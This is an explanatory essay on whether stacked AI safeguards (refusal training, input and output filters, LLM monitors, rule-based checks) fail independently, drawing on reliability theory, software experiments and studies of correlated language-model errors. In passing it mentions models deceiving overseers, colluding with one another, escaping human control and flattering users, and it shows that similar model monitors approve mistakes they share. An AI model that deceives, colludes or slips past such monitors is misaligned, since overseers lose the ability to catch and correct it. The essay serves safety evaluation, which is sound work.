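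The reviewers called the report's evidence about the models' behaviour "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. With random tests, a tester can use statistical confidence to address this question, by calculating how likely a worse system would have been to fail. Nobody can yet do that calculation for a mixture of audits, monitoring and arguments about training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

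METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field is not ready for the auditing that people now ask of outside evaluators. It has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests. If training has only improved their test performance, running the same benchmarks a million more times would lower 3/n without making the models' behaviour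 in use any more certain.

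## Do layered safeguards still help when the layers are learned models?

Layers of protection seem to offer a way round the shortage of tests. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs about 30,000 clean tests to show that a safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, but only 300 to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If two safeguards each miss 1%, and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same request is

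$$0.01\times 0.01=0.0001$$

or 0.01%. A few hundred tests of each layer would then support the same claim as 30,000 tests of a single one, so a good deal depends on whether the failures really are independent.

Engineers call this stacking defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and cites the Swiss cheese model. Its example is infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each work imperfectly but together reduce the risk substantially. It says layers mainly help against accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and less against wider social risks. The later *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) reports that developers now use several safeguards at once because each has limits.

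Vaccines and masks work by different means, but a chatbot's safeguards can all be neural networks trained on similar text. These might include a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, filters on what users type and what the model writes, and a monitor that reads whole conversations.

Even very different layers can fail together. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, argue for layers using an accident from January 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. The accident disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only the fourth prevented a detonation. Multiplying four small failure rates beforehand would have badly underestimated the danger, because a single event disabled most of the mechanisms.

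### From holes to difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows how to calculate the probability of joint failure without assuming independence. It considers systems in which several teams separately write versions of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. A finished program fails on a fixed set of inputs, but nobody knows that set in advance. Eckhardt and Lee therefore considered all the programs the teams might have written and asked what proportion would fail on a given input x. Later writers call this proportion the difficulty of x, or θ(x). For a learned safeguard, the equivalent is the proportion of all the models a training method might have produced that would fail on x.

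Suppose that a developer picks two safeguards separately from the same population. On input x each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall joint failure rate is the average of θ² over the input distribution. Let p be the average of θ, which is the failure rate of a typical single layer, and let σ² be the variance of θ, its average squared distance from p:

$$\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[(\theta-p)^2]=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]-2p\,\mathbb{E}[\theta]+p^2=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]-p^2$$

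Rearranging gives the joint failure rate:

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=p^2+\sigma^2$$

The first term is the figure for independent layers. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The coins don't influence each other, but their results are correlated because both are always tossed under the same condition.

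With safeguards the effect can be much larger. Suppose that 1% of dangerous requests are hard and defeat each layer half the time, while the rest defeat it about 0.5% of the time. Each layer still fails 1% of the time overall:

$$p=0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.00505=0.01$$

But the joint failure rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=0.01\times0.5^2+0.99\times0.00505^2\approx0.0025$$

which is 0.25%, or 25 times the figure for independent layers. The hard requests cause 99% of these joint failures. They also limit what further layers can do:

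| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.125% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.03% |

From the third layer on, each new layer only halves the number of requests that get through, because nearly all the requests that reach it are hard. If some requests defeat every safeguard of this type, adding layers cannot bring the failure rate below the share of those requests.

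The formula gives an average over the pairs a developer might have picked. A particular pair could do better, and might never fail on the same input. The formula also assumes a fixed mix of inputs. If attackers raised the share of hard requests from 1% to 10%, the joint failure rate in the example would rise from 0.25% to about 2.5%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Before Nancy Leveson criticised the Swiss cheese model for assuming independent layers, she had tested that assumption on ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers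 then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

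Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which some students did by calculating the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

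Knight and Leveson found and corrected 45 faults in all, so these were discrete defects in the same sense as Bloch's. Correlated failures therefore don't show that a system's flaws are anything other than ordinary bugs. Once the researchers understood the mistake about angles, they could remove it from every program that contained it. Developers who find that two networks fail on the same inputs, however, usually can't remove the cause from either.

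The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the approach is useless.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Different networks often fail on the same inputs, partly because they learn similar patterns from similar data. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that, on a multiple-choice test of about 12,000 questions, 37 language models all got the same 160 wrong. If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no question that all 37 got wrong, even if each model had been wrong half the time. On some of the 160, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, so a few of the official answers may be mistaken.

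In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many more models using two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

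These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time, which is what matters for layered safeguards. Two filters that can only answer "allow" or "block" always give the same wrong answer when both miss a dangerous request. The leaderboard results are better evidence that models share the causes of their errors than of how much a second layer would help.

In another experiment, which more closely resembles a stack of layers, the researchers simulated employers who each used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error, but the 20 models clearly provided far fewer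 than 20 independent opinions.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of models in a way that allows for their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. An established measure of similarity is

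$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}$$

If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probabilities models give each answer.

They then had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test. Such a monitor would tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more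 alike as the models became more capable, so more capable models may not be better at checking each other.

### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a similar question about whole techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

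They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they check seven techniques against seven such conditions. Two of the conditions, deception by the model and collusion between models, are different problems from ordinary flaws. Their verdicts on the other five are as follows, where "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable:

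| Technique | Safety is costly | Very high or suddenly rising capability | Emergent misalignment | Checking work is as hard as doing it | Safety training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (people rate a model's answers) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback (another model rates them by written principles) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training (a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
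| Debate (two models argue before a human judge) | unclear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering (changing directions inside the network) | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act) | yes | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification (people split tasks among weaker models to train a stronger one) | yes | no | no | no | yes |

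The first three rows are identical. With the two omitted conditions included, human feedback differs from the other two techniques only in being safe from collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three techniques, which are cheap and fit current training methods, carries a high risk. They favour more research on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which they say have the fewest failure modes, and on combining debate with representation engineering.

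Knowing that two techniques fail under the same condition is not enough to work out how often they fail together. Suppose the condition holds 10% of the time, and that each technique fails only under it, with probability 20% and independently of the other. Each then fails 2% of the time overall, and both fail together 0.4% of the time. That is ten times the rate if their failures were completely independent, but the second technique still prevents four-fifths of the first's failures. If both techniques always failed under the condition, the second would prevent none of them, yet the entries in the table would be the same.

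The ranking of techniques is also shaky. In the table, iterated amplification has two failure modes out of seven, the same as representation engineering. But the paper's text says it may also be prone to deception and collusion, which would make four. For Scientist AI, the table marks the effect of rising capability as unclear, while the text describes it as a failure mode.

Several of the techniques are not really separate layers either. Human feedback and AI feedback adjust the parameters of the same model, so a chatbot trained with both still gets only one chance to refuse a request. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a single model to a doughnut, one slice that has a hole in it however much its developers strengthen it. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring and other controls around the model, which are the safeguards that developers most obviously stack.

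Dung and Mai's argument is stronger for conditions that affect every input at once. If capability jumps suddenly, several techniques could stop working at the same time for all users. No test of today's models would show this, however many inputs it covered, because the jump has not happened yet. The relevant variance is between possible futures, and nobody has a sample of those. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it seems most useful as a list of such conditions to investigate.

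### What a correlated layer is worth

A correlated layer usually still reduces risk. Since θ is never more than 1, the average of θ² cannot exceed the average of θ. The two are equal only if every input defeats either all safeguards of that kind or none of them. In the example with hard requests, the second layer stops 75% of what the first one misses. That is still useful, though much less than the 99% an independent layer would stop.

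Knight and Leveson's results support the same conclusion. Their counts imply that the average program failed on about 702 of the million inputs, while the average pair failed together on about 13. A second program would therefore have been right in about 98% of the cases where the first was wrong. If the failures had been independent, it would have been right in about 99.95% of them.

The benefit depends on how the system combines the layers' decisions. If any layer can block a request, adding another cannot let more dangerous requests through. A majority vote has no such guarantee. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some inputs defeat more than half of all possible programs, adding voters can make the system worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model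 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

A second check can also do harm if it can override the first, as happened in Austin when the remote assistant gave the Waymo car a wrong answer.

Letting every layer block requests increases false alarms. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, five independent layers together block 4.9%. Correlation helps here, because layers that make the same mistakes block many of the same requests. But if customers complain, a developer may make every layer more lenient, which reduces protection.

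### Which differences lower the correlation

Layers of two different kinds, A and B, can find different inputs difficult. The joint failure rate is then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B]=p_A\,p_B+\text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both kinds, but unlike a variance, it can also be negative. Suppose each kind has its own 1% of hard requests, with no overlap, and the failure rates are otherwise the same as before. Both layers then fail on about 0.0076% of requests, less than the 0.01% for independent layers.

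*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this on safeguards for AI agents. Each safeguard read an action that an agent proposed, such as deleting a database, and decided whether to block it. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked.

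| Layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first judge missed, while the rules caught nearly nine-tenths, even though they were less accurate on their own than either judge. A developer who chose the second layer by its individual accuracy would therefore have picked the less effective one.

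Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the 1.3% is imprecise. No one was adapting the actions to evade the safeguards, and Yang warns that the result offers no assurance against someone who does. The study also could not establish how much of the overlap between judges came from actions that are hard for any safeguard and how much came from the way language models work.

Using a second model from another company seems to help less than one might expect. On the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, pairs of models from the same company agreed in their mistakes only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other shared features. Most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies. A less capable model's mistakes might be more unusual, but it would also make more of them.

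Testing can also make the layers less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable while making the versions more alike in their remaining failures. Suppose the developers in the earlier example test both layers on the same ordinary requests until neither fails, but never encounter the hard ones. Each layer's failure rate halves, from 1% to 0.5%. The joint failure rate hardly changes, from 0.2525% to 0.25%, because the hard requests were causing almost all the joint failures. Testing the layers together and looking at what gets past both would direct the developers to those requests.

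The layers least like a neural network are ordinary controls on what it can do. An agent whose account has no permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however badly the agent and its monitor misinterpret an instruction. Such controls can have bugs, but these are likely to be discrete and to have little to do with which sentences a language model misinterprets. The controls only work where somebody can write the rule, as with deleting databases and using passwords. Nobody can write a permission setting that stops a chatbot from flattering its users, so the layers against flattery are likely to be other language models, with many of the same blind spots.
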